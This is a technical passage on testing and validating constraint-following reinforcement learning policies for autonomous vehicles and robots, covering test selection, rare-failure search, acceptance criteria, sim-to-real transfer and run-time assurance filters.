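A team that can't test everything has to choose combinations that are likely to expose a failure. Some should use constraint values that were absent from training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with simulated running robots, scaling their target speed by factors from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05 and keeping some factors for testing. The paper treats this as an easier test than a new kind of task. With steps that small, most held-out values have a close neighbour in training. A harder test would leave a whole band out of training, such as every limit between 20 and 30 mph. Once the developer has changed the policy to fix a failure at a held-out value, the team needs a new held-out value for the next test.

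The edges of the constraint range deserve extra tests, because a policy has training data on only one side of them. Setting each of the van's four variables to its lowest or highest level gives 16 corners. Testing only the corners would miss a failure at a middle value. Pairwise testing, another standard approach, covers every pair of values for every two variables. For four variables with five levels each, 25 well-chosen combinations are enough.

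| Combinations tested | Number | Clean trials needed for 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 625 | 1,871,875 |
| Every pair of values | 25 | 74,875 |
| Corners | 16 | 47,920 |

Pairwise testing may miss a failure that depends on three variables, but it can find one that depends on two. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault on faster roads in which Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A team that tested floods only on slow streets, and fast roads only in dry weather, could have missed this fault.

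Each test must also be hard enough to fail a policy that ignores the constraint. A van in traffic moving at 15 mph will stay under a 20 mph limit even if its policy ignores the limit. Li and colleagues call such a pass a false acceptance. They recommend tests that the vehicle will fail unless it changes its speed. The opposite mistake, false rejection, is to fail a vehicle for a situation that no driver could handle.

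Li and colleagues calculate where the hardest fair test lies. Suppose the van wants to join a main road ahead of an approaching car. If the van needs $t$ seconds to reach the merge point and the car travels at the speed limit $v_{\lim}$, the van can go first only if the car is at least this far from the merge point:

$$x_{\min}=v_{\lim}\,t$$

With $t=4$ seconds, this distance is 54 metres on a 30 mph road and 107 metres on a 60 mph road. If a car is 80 metres away, the van therefore has room to merge under the 30 mph limit but has to wait under the 60 mph limit. The team has to recalculate both its hardest tests and the correct response for each constraint value.

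Tests should be densest around such thresholds. Li and colleagues found that autopilots failed most often at the point where they switch from waiting to going. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight autopilots failed this way in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. The tests concentrated on difficult cases, so these are not everyday failure rates.

They also warn that an autopilot which completes a manoeuvre from one starting point may fail if it starts partway through. A van that slows correctly when the 20 mph sign comes into view 50 metres ahead may not do so when the sign first appears 30 metres ahead. Tests of a changing constraint therefore need to cover many starting positions and speeds, as well as the shortest notice.

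Finally, the tests have to cover the operational design domain, including its weather and obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) tested a reinforcement learning policy for drone navigation that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded in every baseline test, but in 90% of tests with a new type of obstacle and only 55% of tests in heavy wind. Training with wind raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%. After retraining, the policy's developers would need to repeat the tests in still air too.

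### Searching for rare failures

Random tests become inefficient when failures are very rare. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. If $f(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in service and $g(x)$ is their probability in the tests, each failure counts with a weight of $f(x)/g(x)$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

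Suppose the road has a hidden patch of ice on one trip in 10,000. The van breaks its speed limit on 20% of those trips and never does so otherwise, so the true rate is 0.00002, or one trip in 50,000. The team runs 1,000 simulated trips and puts ice on half of them. It can expect 100 violations, each with a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{100\times 0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.00002$$

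The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 5.6 million trips to be as precise. But the weights depend on how common the team believes ice is. If ice is actually five times as common, the true failure rate is five times the estimate.

In that example, the team already knew that ice was dangerous. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for dangers that nobody has identified. A second learner controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise, and tries to make the vehicle crash. Warner and colleagues give it these rewards:

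$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision}\\ -\alpha-c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log f(a_t) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the closest the vehicles came to each other, $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants, and $f(a_t)$ is the probability density of the noise added at step $t$. The learner therefore searches for the most likely noise that causes a collision.

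Warner and colleagues used this method on a commercial planner for driverless lorries. The planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it is a conventional controller rather than a learned policy. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the lorry while noise distorted the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres.

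Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes with the commercial planner, so we can be 95% confident that its collision rate under random noise in this scenario is below 0.15%. A simpler planner often used in research crashed in 40.1% of its random tests. After 1,000 training episodes, adaptive stress testing made the commercial planner crash in 94.6% of 300 further episodes.

Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the 30% of noise patterns that bring the vehicles closest together, generates new patterns, and repeats. This method caused nine collisions in 300 episodes. In four of them, the lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

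The diffusion method found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they may be more useful. Adaptive stress testing relied on much less likely noise, with an average log-probability of −2,870 per episode compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. Its collisions also tended to follow similar patterns, a problem called mode collapse. Neither method's collision percentage is an estimate of how often the lorry would crash in service, because both methods deliberately choose harmful noise.

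Some methods learn to control the surrounding traffic instead of the sensor noise. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a model to generate collisions between a self-driving car and another vehicle at a simulated four-way intersection. Learned traffic can easily create situations that no driver could escape, so the team has to check whether each collision was avoidable. For a constraint-adaptive policy, the search could also vary the constraint values and when they change. It should then count constraint violations as failures, because many will not end in a collision.

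A sceptic can object that these methods find only the failures that their search model happens to look for, and Warner and colleagues' results support this. They kept the lorry's planner the same and changed only the search's learning rate, which controls how quickly it updates. The share of training episodes that ended in a collision varied between 3% and 96%. A team that had tried only the setting with the fewest collisions could have concluded that the planner was much harder to crash than it is.

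The usual reply separates finding faults from estimating their frequency, a distinction that Dong and colleagues also draw. A collision found by a search is a real fault in the simulated system, however the search found it, and engineers can replay it and fix its cause. To estimate a rate, the team can draw a tenth of its tests from ordinary conditions and the rest from the search:

$$g(x)=0.1\,f(x)+0.9\,g_{\text{search}}(x)$$

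Failures that the search misses can then still appear in the ordinary tests, and no failure has a weight above 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples. It also maps the sets of failures so that a team can judge how much of those sets its tests cover.

This reply answers the objection for failures that occur reasonably often in ordinary tests. For the rarest failures, the ordinary tenth of the tests still has the sample-size problem. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. The evidence is stronger if several different search methods find nothing and each can find faults that the team has planted.

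### Deciding what is safe enough

The team needs to choose an acceptance criterion before it starts testing, or it may be tempted to pick one that the results meet. An absolute failure rate is the easiest criterion to state, but how strict it is depends on the unit and the harm. If a trial covers one mile, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures per million miles. That might be tolerable for brief speeding by 1 mph, but it would be far too high for injuries, since human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles.

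Comparison with human drivers is the most familiar criterion. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that standards and laws are moving towards requiring a significantly lower accident probability than a human driver's. Dong and colleagues suggest a related principle, "globally at least equivalent", which compares the whole system with human performance or with a system that does not use machine learning. A van could meet a global criterion by being much safer than human drivers on ordinary roads, even if it were less safe than they are near schools.

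Human drivers can also be a poor standard for judging whether a car obeys a particular rule. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that after a November 2025 software update, Waymo said it believed its cars performed better than human drivers around stopped school buses. In the Austin incident the following January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. A car could do better than those drivers and still pass buses regularly. According to NHTSA, Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided on the December recall.

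A third criterion is that a constraint-adaptive policy should be no worse at each constraint value than a policy built for that value alone. This comparison isolates the risk that comes from adaptation. Suppose both policies fail in 0.1% of runs, and the developer wants to show that the adaptive one fails in at most 0.1 percentage points more. To have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 12,400 runs of each policy at each value. An adaptive policy could meet this criterion even if both policies were unsafe, so the developer also needs an absolute limit on the failure rate.

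### Fleet crash rates and rarely active constraints

Driverless taxis now provide extensive evidence on crash rates. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive and for crashes that people do not report.

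An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller improvement, using an earlier period and a different measure. It counted crashes in 2021–2024 that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, from a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the study included no freeway driving, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers their injury rate because fewer people are at risk.

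These are good results for a complete driving system with maps, sensors and remote staff, but they cannot show how well a learned policy follows a changing constraint. The average over crash types also hides large differences. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human rate, while rear-end injury crashes were 48% below it.

A constraint that rarely applies can have no noticeable effect on the average. Suppose a constraint applies on 0.01% of a fleet's 271.3 million miles, or about 27,000 miles. At the human rate, the fleet would have 0.1 injury crashes on those miles. If its cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, it would have one, against a total of about 182.

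More driving does not solve this quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet covered about 100 million in the next six months. A fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's cars cover that distance in less than a month, but they would take about 700 years to cover it on miles where the rare rule applies.

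The average also combines many versions of the software. A single release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, which caused no collisions and so could not have appeared in any crash rate. Engineers found the fault while investigating why the cars were passing buses with extended stop arms more often.

For a rarely active constraint, the useful measure is violations per encounter. If a van met 2,995 stopped school buses in different places and never passed one illegally, its operator could claim a violation rate below 0.1% for that software version.

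## From simulation to the real machine

A fleet may take months to meet 2,995 stopped school buses. A computer as fast as the one in the lorry tests could simulate that many encounters in under two days, but those encounters count as evidence only if the simulated van behaves like the real one. The difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

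### Where the gap comes from

*Physical AI* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into four kinds. A dynamics gap means the simulated machine moves differently from the real one, because a value such as tyre grip is wrong or the simulator leaves out a mechanism. An observation gap means simulated sensor data differ from real data in appearance, calibration or timing. A distribution gap means training leaves out situations the machine will meet. An objective gap means the simulator counts as a success something that would be a failure in reality.

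The van could have all four problems. Its simulator might turn the wheels instantly, while the real steering motor takes 0.3 seconds. The simulated camera might detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at 40 metres, while the real one does so only at 25. If simulated pedestrians always step back from an approaching van, the policy can learn to rely on them doing so. And a clearance check that leaves out the van's mirrors will record 2 metres when the true gap is 1.8.

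Such errors grow during a drive because each action affects what the van observes next. A van that takes a bend slightly wide sees the road from an unfamiliar angle, and may then steer worse. The developer also has to know which error caused a failure, since a better tyre model will not help a van whose camera misses pedestrians.

### Why small errors break constraints

Training tends to push a policy to the limit of its constraint. If passing wide takes longer, the van learns to pass pedestrians as closely as the rules allow, so a small error can break the rules.

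Suppose the van must leave 2 metres of clearance, and the developer accepts a closer pass up to 1% of the time. In the simulator, the clearance is normally distributed with a mean of 2.23 metres and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, which just meets the requirement. The table shows what happens if the real van passes 10 centimetres closer on average, if its clearance varies twice as much, or both.

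| Real van | Average clearance | Standard deviation | Passes under 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as simulated | 2.23 m | 0.10 m | 1% |
| Closer | 2.13 m | 0.10 m | 9% |
| More variable | 2.23 m | 0.20 m | 12% |
| Closer and more variable | 2.13 m | 0.20 m | 25% |

The reward would hardly change, because 10 centimetres barely affects the journey time. To get back to 1% in the last case, the van would need about a third of a metre more clearance in the simulator.

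A cautious policy can show the opposite pattern. On the physical Jackal robot, the navigation policy of He and colleagues succeeded in 90.0% of 500 runs, down from 98.3% in simulation. Its safety rate barely changed, at 99.2% compared with 99.1% in simulation. They had trained the policy to limit the cost of its worst runs and attribute the result to its conservative behaviour. The laboratory layout matched the simulation and the constraint stayed fixed, so the test did not cover changes to either.

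### What domain randomisation leaves open

If $\xi$ stands for the values that domain randomisation varies from one simulator to the next, such as grip, mass and steering delay, the usual constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c(\pi;\xi)\big]\le B$$

This limits the average cost across the simulators. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of them and 40 in the other half meets a budget of 20, but if the real van resembles the second half, the policy's cost on the van will be 40.

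A policy that meets the budget in every simulator can still exceed it on the real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small example. In every simulator, one action leads to a rewarding but costly state 55% of the time, and another does so 50% of the time. In reality, the figures are 60% and 55%. If the budget allows exactly 55%, training chooses the first action because it earns more reward, and the real machine goes over budget. The second action would have stayed within budget. A simulator error of any size can cause this, because the policy has used its whole budget in simulation.

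Training on a wider range of simulators doesn't always help either. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with four ranges of throttle strength, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest. In all four cases, the car broke its constraint when they tested it in a more realistic simulator. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and road, which no throttle setting can make up for.

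### A penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, makes the policy cautious where the simulators' predictions differ. At each step of training, the policy chooses an action $a$ in state $s$. Besides the simulator that carries out the action, $n$ others predict the next state from the same starting point. The program measures how much each quantity in the state, such as position or speed, varies across the predictions, and adds up the variances:

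$$\upsilon(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

It then adds this disagreement to the cost, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a)$$

Training continues as usual, with the same budget but the higher cost.

Suppose the van brakes as hard as it can from 8.9 metres per second, and four simulators with different levels of grip predict speeds of 8.3, 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 a tenth of a second later. The variance is 0.0125, so with a weight of 40 the penalty for that step is 0.5. Gentle braking is possible at every level of grip, so the predictions agree and the penalty is close to zero. The policy therefore learns to slow down early. But the penalty also applies to emergency braking, so the weight must be low enough that the policy is still penalised less for braking hard than for hitting something.

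The safety theorem requires the penalty to be large enough at every state and action:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D(s,a)$$

$D$ is the largest distance between any simulator's predicted next state and the real one. $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change as the state changes. If the condition holds, a policy that meets its budget with the penalty included also meets it on the real machine. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier in front of $L$ is 99, so even small prediction errors require a substantial penalty. $L$ can also be very large near an obstacle, where a few centimetres separate a safe pass from a collision.

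Calculating $D$ requires data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses the disagreement instead. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, $D$ is at most a multiple of the disagreement plus other terms. One of these terms depends on how far the real machine is from the average simulator, and it does not shrink as simulators are added. The proof assumes that this distance is small, that the possible states are bounded, and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount.

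The main danger is an error that all the simulators share. If every simulator leaves out the van's steering delay, their predictions can agree closely and all be wrong, and the penalty will be small where it needs to be large. The assumption that reality is close to the average simulator rules this out in theory, but only real measurements can show whether that assumption is true.

### The SPiDR tests on hardware

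As and colleagues tested reinforcement learning policies on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its area, and harder collisions incurred a higher safety cost. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot followed walking commands and incurred a cost of 1 for each time step in which a joint entered the outer part of its range. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot.

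The SPiDR policies met the budget on both machines. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but went well over it on the real machines. SPiDR's caution did not reduce performance much. The two methods earned similar rewards on the robot, and SPiDR did better on the car because the other policies often overshot the goal. A third method, RAMU, trains against pessimistic estimates in a single simulator. It followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues note that RAMU might have done better with domain randomisation.

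Five or ten trials can show a large difference in average cost but reveal little about rare violations. As and colleagues recommend starting with a high penalty weight on the real machine, then lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the starting weight is high enough, and deciding how high is a matter of judgement. Lowering the weight that far also uses up the safety margin, so a small later change, such as worn tyres, could put the machine over budget.

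A simpler approach is to train with a lower budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the race car with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. The cost on the real car fell but stayed too high. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm didn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation.

### How much margin each constraint needs

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) derive a bound that shows how large the margin might have to be. If a policy's discounted cost is at most $\tilde B$ in the simulator, its real cost is at most

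$$\tilde B+\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. $\varepsilon_T$ is the average difference between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the same difference for the starting state. With $c_{\max}=1$, a discount factor of 0.99, identical starting states and $\varepsilon_T=0.001$, the second term is 9.9. To guarantee that the real cost stays within a budget of 10, the developer would have to train the policy to a simulated cost of at most 0.1. Most policies would do much better than this worst case, but the bound shows how errors of a tenth of a percent per step can add up.

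The margin probably has to vary across the constraint range, because a single margin would be too small at one end or larger than necessary at the other. An error that adds 5 units of cost takes up half of a budget of 10 but only 7% of a budget of 70. Physical errors can instead grow as the constraint loosens. If the real brakes are 10% weaker than the simulated 6 metres per second squared and respond a tenth of a second late, the van overshoots its simulated stopping point by 1.6 metres from 20 mph and by 3 metres from 30 mph.

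There is little direct evidence on whether the gap between simulation and the real machine varies with the constraint value. As and colleagues set one real budget per task, and so do Tangri and Calliess. The closest result comes from the simulated friction tests with a filtered conventional controller, where overestimating the grip by the same amount was much more dangerous on the more slippery surface. Those tests changed the road surface rather than the constraint, but the result is reason enough for a developer to measure the gap at several constraint values, including the strictest.

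### Testing a new policy on an old controller's data

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. It takes real recordings of a controller already known to be safe and estimates the cost that a new policy would have incurred, before that policy controls anything.

Suppose the old controller overtakes cyclists 10% of the time and waits 90% of the time, while the new policy would overtake 20% of the time. Each recorded overtaking manoeuvre then counts double, and each wait counts $0.8/0.9\approx 0.89$ times. If overtaking costs 30 and waiting costs 5, the estimate is

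$$0.1\times 2\times 30+0.9\times 0.89\times 5\approx 10$$

which is what the new policy would cost on average. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on this cost and approves the policy only if the bound is within the limit. A poor simulator leads to more rejected policies or longer data collection, but does not weaken the guarantee.

The old controller must sometimes take the actions that the new policy prefers, because a controller that always waits provides no data about overtaking. The weights multiply over a trip, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the old controller to take the recorded action at each of ten successive steps, the trip gets a weight of 1,024. Dejavu caps the weights, which can make the estimated cost too low.

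Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, using a second, deliberately different simulator to stand in for the real world. The method allows a 10% chance that any policy it ever deploys is unsafe, and the results stayed within that limit over 20 training runs per task. SPiDR was also safe but earned less reward, and its penalty had to be tuned separately for each task. Dejavu's data allowance on the two larger tasks was 10 million steps, or about 280 hours of driving for a van taking ten steps a second. A constraint-adaptive policy would need enough recordings at each constraint value it is meant to cover. The guarantee also holds only if the real dynamics stay the same, so it would not cover a change from dry to wet roads.

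### How well simulated failures predict real ones

The most direct check is to run the same tests in simulation and on the real machine. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car and a detailed simulation of it. They tested two controllers, neither of which used reinforcement learning. One had learned to steer from camera images by imitating recorded driving. The other used a depth sensor to detect obstacles and planned its path by conventional methods.

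They also tried two intermediate setups. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the track while its controller received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, they inserted simulated objects into the real sensor data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| Controller and test | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
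|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator rejected a controller that worked on the real machine and passed two that failed. The samples are small. The difference between 0 and 4 failures in eight runs could be due to chance, but the difference between 5 and 0 in five runs is unlikely to be. Mixed-reality tests matched the real failure counts in every row.

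To find out why the depth-sensor controller failed, researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from errors in detecting the obstacles. The simulated car also steered inaccurately, with a left-turn radius 45% too small, but sensing errors affected the overall results more, so improving only the steering model would not have fixed the main problem.

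### Showing that a simulator is credible

A simulator may be accurate enough to find software faults but not to show that a van keeps its distance. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and recommends judging simulation evidence against the specific decision it supports. Only 61 of the studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A team that measures only one area cannot tell, for example, whether a flaw in the simulated images would change the result of a safety test.

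The team first has to state the use, such as showing that the van keeps 2 metres from pedestrians at up to 20 mph on dry roads. It then runs the same software through matching scenarios in the simulator and on the real van. The error measure should be the one that matters for the constraint. A simulated path might be within 5 centimetres of the real one on average, yet 40 centimetres off at the moment the van passes the pedestrian. For clearance, the useful measure is the shortfall

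$$e=d_{\text{sim}}-d_{\text{real}}$$

where $d$ is the smallest distance to the pedestrian during the pass. Suppose the team runs 59 independent pairs and the largest shortfall is 0.3 metres. It can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of future passes in the same conditions will have a shortfall no larger than that. It should therefore accept a simulated pass only if the clearance is at least 2.3 metres. Covering 99% of future passes would take 299 pairs.

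The team should also compare the test results. A test that the van passes in simulation but fails in reality creates false confidence, while one that it fails only in simulation is a false alarm and wastes engineers' time. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading if most tests are easy. With obstacles on straight stretches of track, both controllers in the model-car study passed every run in all four arrangements. If 90 of 100 paired tests are that easy and the results differ in half of the other ten, agreement is still 95%. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for paired tests close to the line between passing and failing.

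The team has to document the region of validity defined by the paired runs. For the van, this means the speeds, road surfaces, lighting and constraint values tested, along with the software and vehicle versions. Outside that region, a pass in simulation does not establish that the real van would pass, unless the team can justify extending the results. UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles recommend such a justification. The car-safety programme Euro NCAP allows idealised sensing in its virtual tests, so a good result in those tests does not show that a car can detect pedestrians.

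Retraining the policy can make simulator results a less reliable guide to the real machine, even if the simulator stays the same. Reinforcement learning may find a manoeuvre that earns a high reward only because of a simulator error, and the paired runs of the old policy may not include that manoeuvre. Checking the results in a second simulator can help, but both simulators may have the same error.

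Paired runs can also make real tests go further. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulated results to reduce the uncertainty in a real average. Let $F_i$ be a real measurement, such as the smallest clearance on a trip, and $G_i$ its simulated counterpart. With $n$ pairs and $k$ additional simulated runs $G'_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

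The first sum corrects for the difference between simulation and reality, and the second uses the cheap simulated runs. The best choice of $\beta$ multiplies the variance of the ordinary average by

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated measurements. With 100 pairs and 10,000 extra simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 makes the estimate as precise as about 505 real runs. A correlation of 0.3 makes it worth only 110.

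Luo and colleagues report more precise estimates for autonomous driving and for a four-legged robot. They stress that the method estimates averages, so a team still has to measure the worst cases and test known failures separately. The method also provides little information about violations if none of the real runs includes one. For a constraint-adaptive policy, the team should check the correlation separately at each constraint value.

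### Stages between the simulator and the street

Developers usually replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages, so that a fault can appear before it can hurt anyone.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Faulty logic, and failures in dangerous situations | Errors in the simulated vehicle, sensors and people |
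| Hardware in the loop | Also the onboard computer or other components | Delays, lost messages and overloaded processors | Real grip and, usually, real sensor data |
| Vehicle in the loop | Also the vehicle's motion | Steering and braking errors | Errors in simulated sensor data |
| Closed track | The vehicle, its sensors and the road | Combined errors in planned scenarios | Unplanned behaviour and conditions absent from the track |
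| Supervised operation | Everything, with a person ready to intervene | Unexpected people, signs and weather | Rare events, and what would have followed without the intervention |

A constraint-adaptive policy needs to be tested under changing constraints at every stage. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can measure how long a new speed limit takes to reach the policy and the safety filter, and whether it reaches both at the same time. On a closed track, the team can repeat the hardest simulated changes with the real van and compare the results.

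A test on real hardware may use a different machine from the one that will go into service. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) ran policies trained in simulation, along with a safety filter, on quadrotors that imitated spacecraft. The policies and the filter coped with real disturbances without further training. However, the quadrotors followed scaled-down, computer-calculated spacecraft paths, so the test did not cover real thrusters. A second filter kept the quadrotors away from the walls and each other. This precaution is sensible, but the team running such a test has to record every intervention by the second filter, or it may credit the policy with safety that the second filter provided.

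Track tests can also be too few to check a simulator's predictions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a thorough simulated assessment of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe, followed by tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ on the Mcity track. The track tests were meant to show that the procedure works with real vehicles. Limited resources kept them from being comprehensive, so they do not establish how well the simulated crash rates predict real ones.

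In supervised operation, a good safety driver will often brake before the van violates a constraint. The team can replay each intervention in the simulator to estimate what the van would have done, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated pedestrians are. The team can also start with a larger clearance than the rules require and reduce it as paired data accumulate, provided the remaining margin still covers the largest shortfall it has measured.

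## Monitoring and overriding the policy at run time

A safety driver who brakes before the van gets too close to somebody is correcting the policy while it runs. Run-time assurance automates this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as separating a primary controller, which pursues the task, from a mechanism that checks its commands and alters the unsafe ones. The primary controller can be a learned policy, a conventional controller or a person.

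F-16 fighters have carried such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014 to supervise their pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Three ways to correct a command

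Suppose the van is travelling at 30 mph, 20 metres from the edge of a pedestrian's clearance, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². The backup controller would brake at 6 m/s².

A switching design passes on the policy's command until the next step would leave the safe set, then hands over to the backup controller. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the rule as

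$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set}\\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The van would accelerate for another 0.3 seconds and then brake as hard as it can. This design, often called Simplex, takes little computation, but its interventions are abrupt. Near the edge of the safe set, control can also switch repeatedly between the two controllers. A latch prevents this by keeping the backup controller active until the machine meets a separate release condition.

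Another design uses a barrier function to find the safe action nearest to the policy's:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\lVert a'-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

With the barrier condition used earlier for the van, it would brake at about 3.7 metres per second squared. The correction is smoother, but the software must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and sometimes no available action meets the condition. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, tested such a filter in simulation with a conventional flight controller. Their proof does not account for the aircraft's actuator limits. They note that simply clamping the commands to those limits, or relaxing the safety condition to accommodate them, loses the formal guarantee.

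Blending mixes the two commands:

$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. At $\lambda=0.37$, the van would brake at about 1.6 metres per second squared. Control changes gradually, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that blends are hard to certify because the two commands can cancel each other out. If the policy steers left around a cyclist and the backup controller steers right, the blended command may send the van straight ahead.

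Jäger and colleagues chose switching for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Before the robot drives, a program computes a safe region for each narrow range of path curvature. While it drives, the software estimates which curvatures lie ahead and lets the primary controller continue only if the predicted state is safe for all of them. A developer could treat a range of clearances or speed limits the same way.

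The tests show how much a theoretical guarantee can depend on the model behind it. In 4,000 idealised simulations where a fault reversed a conventional controller's steering, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within its limit every time. On the real robot, the same look-ahead let it stray by more than 11 metres. Looking half a second ahead left three violations, all with a version that alternated between two backup controllers, and looking 0.75 seconds ahead left none.

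They then used a 0.6-second look-ahead to supervise a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person rather than through reinforcement learning. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path and needed about one intervention per run.

### The backup-set method and the F-16 tests

All three designs need a safe set, which is hard to compute in advance for a complicated machine. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid computing the whole set. Their system, Guardrails, checks only whether the aircraft could still escape from its present state. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

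1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state for $T$ seconds.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path.
3. It checks that the path ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely.
4. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command according to the result.

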